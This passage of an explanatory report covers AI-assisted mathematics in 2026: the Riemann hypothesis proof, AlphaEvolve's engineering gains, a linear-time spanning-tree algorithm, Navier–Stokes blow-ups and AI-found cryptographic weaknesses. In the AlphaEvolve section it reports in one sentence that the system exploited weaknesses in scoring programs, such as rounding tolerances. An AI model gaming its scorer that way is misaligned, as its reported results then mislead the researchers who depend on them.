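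The starting number, 2, is called the base, and a composite number can pass the test with some bases. For example, 2,047 = 23 × 89 passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, trying all the bases up to a fairly small limit catches every composite number. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that this limit can be 2 × (log n)². For a number with 1,024 binary digits, log n is about 710, so the test needs about a million bases.

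Miller's argument needs the hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions. If a composite number passes the test with a certain base, one of the patterns that define these functions must equal 1 at that base. The hypothesis guarantees a small base where that pattern has a different value, so the number fails the test there. Alpöge's theorems cover every Dirichlet L-function, so Miller's test is now proved to be always correct.

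In practice, programs use random bases. Michael Rabin showed that for any odd composite number above 9, at most a quarter of the possible bases make the test wrongly accept it as prime. With 40 random bases, the chance of accepting a composite number is therefore less than one in 10^24, and many programs use fewer. If each base takes a thousandth of a second, 40 bases take 0.04 seconds and a million take about 17 minutes. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a different test that is always correct and needs no unproved assumption. Programmers therefore have little reason to switch to Miller's version.

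The new proof still improves on October's result. When mathematicians can exclude zeros only beyond 7/8, the same kind of argument needs roughly (log n)^8 bases, or more than 10^22 for a number of this size. Running Miller's test with guaranteed results was impossible and is now only slow. This is real progress in theory, but it only weakly supports the effects claim.

The proof doesn't break encryption either. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding two large primes from their product. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that a better estimate of how many primes there are does not reveal which two somebody multiplied. Attackers also never needed a proof, because if a factoring method worked only when the Riemann hypothesis was true, they could have run it before November and checked the answer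 by multiplying. The section on cryptography discusses new methods of attack.

### The explanation that is still missing

Mathematicians hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also explain why the primes behave so regularly and supply methods for other problems. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and he put this proof last. On first analysis, it seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetry.

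In September, Tao had warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil a famous problem as a source of further advances. He was writing about the Navier–Stokes equations, but the concern applies here too. People who spend years on a problem develop new tools, and a finished proof removes much of the reason to work on it. Anyone who can extract the tools in Alpöge's proof can use them, and Tao noted that mathematicians at least have a human author to ask, though Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument when he released it. He expects to simplify it, write it up properly and give talks about it.

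Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the volunteers who first tried to shorten the proof could remove at most 8 per cent of the code by deleting unused parts, and their version never compiled. They found that the final argument makes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest builds the tools, including established theories that Mathlib did not contain. If somebody rewrites those parts to Mathlib's standards, other people could reuse them in their own formalizations, even if nobody adopts the new argument.

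On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and the readable edition has 300,000 lines with notes to guide the reader. An ordinary computer can build the compact edition in one to two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted it. Nobody has written the proof out in prose, but Jay estimates from the original's ratio of code to text that it would take fewer than 1,300 pages, which is short enough for specialists to read.

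Accounts for human readers have so far explained the easier steps. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with several AI models, covers only the zeta function. It reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation that also leaves out the central arithmetic bound. Both show how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the estimate, but readers who want to know why the estimate is true still have to study the Lean code.

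Checking a proof in Lean also does not verify a written account of it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only Lean code, but any paper based on that code will need to be checked separately.

Mathematicians are interested enough that this work will probably continue. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 2026) reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. The claim about technique depends on what specialists like him can extract from the proof. They have had only two weeks, so the lack of applications to other problems is not yet evidence against the claim.

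The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The rules do not require the winner to explain the proof to everyone's satisfaction, but until now mathematicians usually had to understand a proof before they could accept it.

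### What one famous success measures

The Riemann hypothesis has three advantages as a test of AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute put it on its list of Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, so nobody could have picked it afterwards to make a model look good. Generations of specialists had tried and failed to prove it, whereas many Erdős problems had stayed open through neglect. Independent checks leave almost no doubt that the answer is right.

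The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came earlier than at least one leading expert seemed to expect. After OpenAI's October release, Tao called its partial result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The full proof came within weeks. His forecast allowed for a proof in 2026, but he probably would not have chosen 2050 if he had thought a proof was likely within weeks. This is a reason to give less weight to forecasts that other famous problems will take decades, although we cannot judge from one forecast how wrong experts were in general.

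The problem's fame also made the result a symbol. Yates compares it to Move 37, the surprising move with which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo helped beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the result marks the beginning of superintelligence. People who name a problem in advance as a warning sign should take its solution seriously. But this solution shows that AI can contribute decisively to a proof in number theory, a subject with a huge literature and exact checks, and it is much weaker evidence about what AI can do in work that has neither.

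It is also unclear how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. Quanta Magazine noted that Alpöge, an expert, spent months guiding the model, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the approach and the simpler setting where it began, and he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The checkers confirmed the theorem, but not this account of how he and Claude found it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since the announcement came a day after its stock-market debut. Alpöge denies that this explains the timing.

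The result shows that an expert working with an unreleased model can solve a problem of this difficulty. Even a full account of the proof would not show how likely the same pair would be to solve the next one. AI has contributed to solutions of two of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were open in August 2026, but we can't calculate a success rate from that because nobody outside the companies knows how often their models have tried the other four, or how much computing those attempts used.

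## AlphaEvolve, spanning trees and the Navier–Stokes equations: which results changed something in use

It is too early to expect applications of the Riemann proof, because pure mathematics has often taken decades to find uses outside the subject. Axios' *AI is changing math* suggests that AI's growing mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. At least one AI system that has set mathematical records, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, has also saved computing time in Google's data centres. Two results that theorists rate far more highly, on spanning trees and on the Navier–Stokes equations, have had no comparable practical effect.

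### How far mathematics is from patents

In a 2017 study in *Science*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University used citations to link 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research papers. They gave a paper distance 1 if a patent cites it, distance 2 if no patent cites it but a distance-1 paper does, and so on.

Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern's business school, reports that 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation connect to a patent in this way, typically in two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents, and computer science was among the closest.

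These chains show that a theorem may have influenced an invention, but not that the invention used it. Researchers often cite a paper only as background, so a theorem four steps from a patent may have contributed nothing. But inventors also rarely cite mathematics they learned from textbooks, and US law does not allow patents on mathematical formulas as such. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of theorems turned out to be useful, though it suggests that pure mathematics mostly reaches inventions through several layers of other research.

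Medical scanning is a well-documented example of the delay. An X-ray measures the total density along a line through the body, and a scanner must calculate the density at each point from many such totals. Suppose a patch of four squares has densities 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The row totals are 3 and 7, and the column totals are 4 and 6. A patch with 0 and 3 in the top row and 4 and 3 in the bottom row has the same four totals, so row and column totals are not enough to determine the densities. Adding the total along the diagonal from top left to bottom right distinguishes the two patches, because it is 5 in the first and 3 in the second.

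Johann Radon published a formula for the general problem in 1917, and Godfrey Hounsfield's team scanned its first patient in 1971, but Radon's paper did not lead to the scanner. The physicist Allan Cormack, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in medicine with Hounsfield, solved the problem independently and learned of Radon's work only years later. Later scanners used methods closely related to Radon's formula.

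Examples like this make mathematics look more useful than it usually is. People remember Radon's formula because scanners exist, and nobody keeps a list of the theorems from 1917 that never found a use. Cormack's experience also shows that a theorem can come before an application without causing it.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in a white paper in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

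1. It takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and measures how well it does.
4. The database keeps the versions that score well, along with some that work differently, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

This kind of search requires a task that a computer can score quickly. It also helps if the score can improve gradually, because a check that only accepts or rejects a finished proof can't show which failed attempts came closer.

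For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to search for an answer within a time limit instead of writing the answer directly. It kept the programs that found the best answers. The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it for about 20 per cent, or roughly ten problems.

One improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 for circles in a plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

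AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers, or matrices, with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method uses 64. Strassen's method, which multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, uses 49 when applied twice.

Later in 2025, Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It again matched many known results and improved some. They also found it good at exploiting weaknesses in a scoring program, such as a tolerance for rounding errors, so they had to write these programs carefully.

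### What Google gained from it

Google runs jobs from all its services on shared machines. A job needs both processors and memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what it has left of the other. Suppose two machines each have four free processors, but one has 4 gigabytes of free memory and the other has 16. A job that needs four processors and 4 gigabytes fits on either. On the second machine, it would leave 12 gigabytes that no other job could use, because no processors would be left.

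AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that rates each machine for each waiting job. The team scored candidate functions in a simulator using records of past workloads, then tested the best one on more recent workloads that the search had not used. Google put the function into service across its data centres, and by May 2025 had used it for more than a year. According to the white paper, measurements after the change confirmed the simulator's results, and the function recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. A saving of 0.7 per cent on computing that costs $10 billion a year would be worth $70 million.

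The second gain was in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel, a small program that runs constantly on Google's AI chips, by 23 per cent on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel had taken about a twentieth of the training time.

In a third example, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit design for an upcoming chip, and Google's engineers accepted the change. This was less useful than it appears because, according to the white paper, software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving.

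Google measured all these gains itself and did not publish the full cost of the searches. Still, its results are much stronger evidence for the effects claim than a prediction would be, because Google named the systems that changed, said how much they improved and compared them with versions its own engineers had written.

### Whether the mathematics led to the savings

AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster by improving a kernel that multiplies large matrices. These matrices do not fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size of the tiles. The team searched for the rule on one set of matrix sizes and checked it on others. The kernel still multiplies in the ordinary way, so the speedup did not come from AlphaEvolve's record for 4 × 4 matrices.

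The record would be hard to use in such a kernel. Applying it repeatedly to tables with 1,024 rows would take about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. But such methods need more additions and move more data than the ordinary method, which AI chips have circuits built to run.

The kissing number result and the scheduling function are even less closely related, since assigning jobs to machines did not require an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve could search for both because a computer could score candidate solutions to each.

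Mathematics may still have helped the team develop the method. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used a similar loop, improved a record in combinatorics in 2023 and also found better rules for packing items into bins. Assigning jobs to machines is a packing problem in which each item has several sizes, one for each resource. Mathematical records make good tests for such systems because outsiders can check them, whereas only Google can check results from its data centres. This benefit of working on open problems doesn't depend on anybody using the solutions, and the team could also have developed the loop on engineering tasks alone.

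Some of the optimism about AI and science rests on shared methods of this kind. Axios quotes Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, who pointed out that many parts of science combine engineering with mathematics and expected that models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields" within 12 months. AlphaEvolve supports a narrower version of this view by showing that one system can work on both engineering and mathematics when each task has a fast, reliable score.

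### The minimum spanning tree problem

A spanning tree connects every point of a network without forming a loop, and a minimum spanning tree does so at the lowest total cost. Suppose a company wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D, and can build any of these links:

| Link | Cost |
|---|---|
| A–B | 1 |
| B–C | 2 |
| A–C | 3 |
| C–D | 4 |
| B–D | 5 |
| A–D | 6 |

Three links are enough to connect the four towns. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six links, but four of those choices form a triangle and leave out a town. The other 16 are spanning trees. The cheapest, A–B, B–C and C–D, costs 7.

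Joseph Kruskal's 1956 method finds the cheapest spanning tree by going through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skipping any that would close a loop. It takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C and takes C–D. The slow part is sorting the links by cost, which needs about 20 comparisons per link for a million links.

Otakar Borůvka published an older method in 1926, while working on an electricity network in Moravia. The method selects the cheapest link from each town. Here it selects A–B for both A and B, B–C for C and C–D for D, so one round connects every town. In a larger network, the first round produces clusters of towns, and the next round adds the cheapest link from each cluster to another. Every round at least halves the number of clusters, so a million towns need at most 20 rounds.

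Any method has to look at every link at least once, since a link it skipped might be the cheapest. So no method can be faster than linear time, in which the work is at most a fixed multiple of the number of links.

### From random samples to a guaranteed linear method

David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached linear time in 1995 with a method that uses random choices. Salavatipour and Yu (2025), in *Linear-Time MST and Arborescences*, explain it using "heavy" links. Given a set of links without loops, another link is heavy if adding it closes a loop in which it is the most expensive. A heavy link can't belong to the minimum spanning tree, because removing it from the loop would leave every town connected at a lower cost.

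The method first runs two rounds of Borůvka's algorithm, which leave at most a quarter as many clusters as towns. It then takes a random sample of the remaining links, including each with probability one half, and solves this smaller problem by the same method. Using that solution, it discards every heavy link in the network and solves what is left. In the example above, if the sample's solution were A–B, B–C and C–D, the other three links would all be heavy, and discarding them would finish the search.

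A random sample of half the links is usually enough to identify most of the useless ones. On average, the number of links that survive is at most twice the number of clusters, however many links there were originally. The problems shrink so quickly that the total work stays proportional to the original number of links. The answer is always correct, and the random choices affect only the running time.

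Theorists also wanted a deterministic method, which makes no random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came very close to linear time with a method whose running time is proportional to the number of links multiplied by α, the inverse Ackermann function. α grows without limit but extremely slowly. Cristian, in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, notes that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. By comparison, the base-2 logarithm, which also grows slowly, is about 266 for 10^80.

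The computer scientists Song, Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman removed this last factor on 23 November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Song 2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), and they verified, simplified and clarified the argument. The table ignores each method's fixed multiple, which can differ greatly between methods.

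| Year | Method | Work for m links and n towns | Extra factor for a million towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Borůvka | m × log n | At most 20 |
| 1995 | Karger, Klein and Tarjan | m on average, with random choices | 1 |
| 2000 | Chazelle | m × α | At most 4 |
| 2026 | Khanna, Putterman and Song | m, guaranteed | 1 |

The new algorithm may also imply that an older one is faster than anyone had proved. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic method that is within a constant factor of the fastest possible method that uses edge weights only by comparing them. They could not determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm also uses edge weights only in this way, then Pettie and Ramachandran's method runs in linear time, and programmers have had a linear-time deterministic method since 2002.

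### Why running times should hardly change

Minimum spanning trees have many uses, from planning networks to grouping similar data. The 2026 result removes the factor α from Chazelle's bound for finding them, but α is at most about 4 on any network that anyone could build. A large enough constant factor in the new method would cancel that gain. For example, a linear method that takes 50 steps per link is slower than one that takes 10 × α steps, which is at most about 40.

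Few programmers use Chazelle's method. Common software libraries rely on Kruskal's method or similar ones, which take little code and run fast on ordinary networks. On real machines, the time spent fetching data from memory can matter more than the number of comparisons. The random method, available since 1995, runs in linear time on average but has not replaced the methods in common use.

A guarantee that doesn't depend on chance could help someone who needs a firm limit on how long every run takes. This use is narrow because the random method always gives the right answer and is unlikely to cause long delays on large networks. The result would count as a practical effect if someone wrote a version that beat the standard programs on real networks, but the theorem gives little reason to expect one.

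Theorists value the spanning tree result because it settles whether randomness is needed to reach linear time. The method might also help with other network problems, which would support the claim that solving open problems produces techniques useful elsewhere. Since the main ideas came from a model, the result is also good evidence of what that model can do with little guidance.

On the same day, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This result could not lead to a faster program, even in principle. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Short sequences of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of a large table. The proofs show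 that, in most number systems, no sequence of polynomial length can compute the permanent.

Anthropic's lower limit on the length is somewhat higher than OpenAI's, and both are far below the roughly 2^n steps of the best known method. Aaronson notes that theorists have considered the problem a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, so these limits may be a more important advance than the spanning-tree algorithm. In practice, they rule out something that programmers had already failed to find.

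### What it means for a fluid to blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. So an important theorem about them seems more likely to have practical effects than one about prime numbers. The Millennium Prize Problem is to determine whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

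A quantity blows up if it grows without bound in a finite time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square reaches 2 after half a second, 10 after 0.9 seconds and 1,000 after 0.999 seconds, and has no finite value at one second. A quantity that doubles every second does not blow up, because it is finite at every moment, however large it becomes.

Conservation of energy does not rule out infinite speeds in a fluid, even though the fluid has only a limited amount of energy. The Navier–Stokes equations allow any flow pattern to repeat at half the size and twice the speed, in a quarter of the time. Each smaller copy fills an eighth of the volume with four times the energy density, so it needs only half the energy. If each copy could produce the next, and the first took one second, the whole infinite chain would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds. Viscosity,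 the friction within the fluid, tends to smooth out differences in speed, but for decades mathematicians could not tell whether it always prevents a blow-up, in which speeds become infinite.

### What the September and November proofs established

The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, A in unlimited space and B in a space that repeats in every direction. Statements C and D say that a blow-up can happen in these two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September.

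In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest. A smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin, and its core shrinks and speeds up while the total energy stays finite. The force must remain smooth because an infinite force could produce infinite speed. Several terms in the equations therefore have to cancel almost exactly as they become very large, leaving only a gentle force.

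Mathematicians had already developed much of the method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built blow-ups from an infinite cascade of layers, each a harmless flow by itself. Combining the layers made the outside force too rough to meet the prize's conditions. The AI-assisted teams found ways to keep the force smooth, though OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University disagree about how the company came to this approach.

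The September proof settled the official problem using a carefully designed force, but left open the more natural question of whether a fluid always stays smooth without one. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved an unforced blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's agents had also produced an unforced Euler result in September. Both November proofs have versions that a computer can check.

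### The cost of the September proof

About 10,000 AI agents working at the same time produced OpenAI's solution. They reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents on this problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

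That is more than the $1 million prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim, and thousands of times the estimated cost of a typical result in the company's October release. According to Axios, an earlier Claude run that improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis used 31 million tokens and about 60 subagents. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 4,000 times as many tokens.

OpenAI launched agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes when the Euler result made it look the most promising, so the other Millennium problems didn't get an equal chance. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. The proof shows what a very large, partly guided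 search can achieve, but not how likely a single model is to solve such a problem by itself.

OpenAI wrote that it published the proof to report on the progress of its models. By its own account, the company wanted to measure the models' ability and had no particular application in mind.

### Why aircraft designers don't need the answer

The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations stop working at very small scales. Quanta Magazine gives this as the reason blow-ups, in which the equations predict infinite speed, have no immediate practical consequences. OpenAI similarly notes that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up marks the point where the equations stop describing it.

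The prize problem also assumes that the fluid cannot be compressed, and this assumption would fail even earlier. It is a good approximation for air only well below the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. Air accelerating towards infinite speed would start to compress, and engineers would need different equations.

A simulation also solves the equations only approximately. To model the air around a wing, a program divides the space into cells, stores a speed and a pressure for each, and updates them in small time steps. The calculation misses swirls smaller than a cell, so engineers add an approximate model of turbulence and adjust it to fit experiments. They then compare the results with measurements from wind tunnels or test flights.

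Engineers also say that a simulation has "blown up" when it produces absurdly high speeds, usually because the time steps were too long or the cells were badly arranged. Engineers had to deal with such failures before September, and the proof doesn't help them predict which ones will occur. A proof that every flow stays smooth would not have helped much either, because it need not show how small the cells must be for an accurate forecast.

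Scientific American's description of the Navier–Stokes equations as "fatally flawed" is defensible as a claim about the mathematics of an ideal fluid, but misleading about their use. Engineers trust the equations because decades of measurements agree with them under the conditions that matter for aircraft and pipes, and a vortex that depends on huge terms cancelling precisely does not change those measurements.

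### What could follow for the study of fluids

Researchers in the field mostly expect a better understanding of fluids. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. A 2013 study of the Euler equations found one in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, explained that the wall may cause the singularity in such cases, while in a space without walls any singularity must arise from the fluid alone.

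A precise description of how the blow-up happens could help people who study turbulence, in which large swirls pass their energy to smaller ones, because the blow-up is an extreme version of motion concentrating at ever smaller scales. Physicists would have to use experiments and simulations to find out whether real turbulence does anything similar.

The proof might also help people who write software that simulates fluids. They often test their code on flows whose exact solution they already know. The flow in the proof, stopped shortly before the blow-up, would be a very demanding test because its speed changes sharply over tiny distances. This would be a modest use, and someone would first have to turn the proof into numbers that a program can read.

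The method of layers could be used more widely than the theorem. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already applied it to several systems of equations before the AI teams took it up. If others now use the improved version to determine when further equations break down, that will support the claim about techniques. Any effect on engineering would still require the extra steps that Ahmadpoor and Jones counted between mathematics and patents.

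### When the thing found is the thing used

AlphaEvolve's scheduling function changed Google's data centres because Google could deploy it without first interpreting it, extending it or finding a use for it. The score that guided the search measured the computing resources Google wanted to save, so a higher score meant a larger saving if the simulator was accurate. The rule for tile sizes worked the same way.

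The Navier–Stokes proof establishes a fact about an idealised fluid. Someone would have to use that fact to make a better turbulence model or program before it could affect an aircraft. The difficulty of the problem doesn't change this. It had been unsolved for about 90 years, but the saving came from the scheduling problem, which was routine engineering.

A usable result must also be clearly better than what people already have. A programmer could run the spanning-tree algorithm, but existing methods leave little room for improvement. The Hadamard matrix of order 668, found in August, also offers little practical improvement. Such matrices have uses, and NASA's Mariner 9 spacecraft used a code based on one of order 32 to send pictures from Mars in 1971. But an engineer who wanted a matrix of about order 668 could already have used one of order 664 or 672.

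Both conditions concern direct effects, but a theorem can also matter indirectly. Theory may help engineers decide which designs are worth trying, and Radon's formula did resemble what later scanners used. Direct effects are much easier to attribute, though. Google could compare its data centres before and after the change, while historians still have to work out whether scanners would have been developed just as soon without Radon.

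AI mathematics is therefore most likely to bring practical gains soon on tasks where a computer can score the actual object people will use and the current version leaves room for improvement. Schedules, circuits and numerical routines meet these conditions more often than famous conjectures do. A faster way to break a widely used cipher would also qualify, because an attacker could run it as soon as it existed.

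## Cryptography: where a mathematical result has immediate consequences

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or explain the weaknesses. Both will replace the older cryptography in their own systems years earlier than planned.

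### Why internet security depends on unproved beliefs

A browser and a website that have never communicated before need to agree on a secret key, even though an eavesdropper may read every message between them. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, the easy calculation is multiplying two primes. A computer multiplies 6,841 by 7,919 almost instantly to get 54,173,879, but someone who has only the product and tries the primes in order needs nearly 900 divisions to find a factor. Much faster methods exist, but even the best publicly known one is far too slow to factor the 2,048-bit products used in RSA-2048.

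Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a rule for adding points on a curve. A computer can quickly work out the result of adding a point to itself a huge, secret number of times, but recovering that number from the result appears to be very hard.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. A proof that factoring has no fast method would also settle P versus NP, since a computer can check a factorization quickly. The security engineer Hurst explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a system would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently, but they don't know how hard that problem is.

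Their confidence comes mainly from failed attempts. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. But most experts also believed the unit distance conjecture after 80 years of failed attempts, and an AI model disproved it. Failures by human mathematicians are now weaker evidence that a problem is hard.

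An attacker could use a fast method for either problem immediately, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives attackers nothing new to run. The method would also work on old messages that an eavesdropper had stored in encrypted form.

### What the companies disclosed and withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are unaffected. The standards use different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves, and NIST released them in 2024 to protect against attacks by future quantum computers.

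The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

Both companies had expected to need several more years to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The deadlines that Hurst and Otto (2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*) give for other organisations were all set before the December announcements.

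| Organisation | Deadline for the switch | Effect of the AI findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Moved forward by several years |
| Google | 2029 | None announced |
| US federal government | 2030, previously 2035 | None announced; an executive order had already moved it earlier in 2026 |
| British organisations with high-value data or critical systems | 1 January 2031 | None |

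### How the US and British agencies responded

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency, which both breaks codes and protects government secrets, had warned that the discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat". It told owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch (NSA, 2026). Bellovin points out that some government secrets must be protected for 75 years or more, so the agency has more reason to hurry than most organisations.

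The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer public statement. They wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, but that AI models' ability to solve open mathematical problems has "real implications" for digital security. The agencies thus endorsed the claim that solving these problems has practical effects, but they gave no details that would let outsiders test it.

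British officials confirmed that the discovery exists but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) adds that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, considers the discovery new and valid. The agency kept its timetable and still recommends a measured approach for most users.

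NIST has said less. In its statement of 3 December, it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ones. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the statement names no algorithms and does not appear to address the private findings.

The Financial Times reported that AI research by OpenAI and Anthropic did not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). Bellovin similarly infers that AI has made no progress on factoring, since the NSA still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

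Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, goes further and infers from the same advice that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA already preferred the same alternatives in its earlier guidance. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed Valsorda's inference.

Even if he is right, a curve that cryptographers call "broken" may still take too long to attack in practice. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about 2^128 steps, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if somebody found a method that took 2^100 steps, but that method would still need about 40,000 years at the same speed.

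### The September factoring records

AI agents had already helped set two public records in cryptography in September. RSA Laboratories had published a list of numbers to factor as a challenge, each the product of two large primes. From 2020 until September, the largest one anyone had factored had 829 binary digits, or bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September using the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September using Claude.

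The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and Lu and Weis ran it on idle machines. Anyone can check the answers with one multiplication. The work was good engineering, but it did not resolve an open conjecture or change what mathematicians know about how hard factoring is.

Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the usual formula for the best publicly known method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit number, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one. Security agencies have advised against 1,024-bit keys for more than a decade, so the records mainly affect people who ignored that advice or own equipment they can't update.

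### Which case is better evidence of practical value

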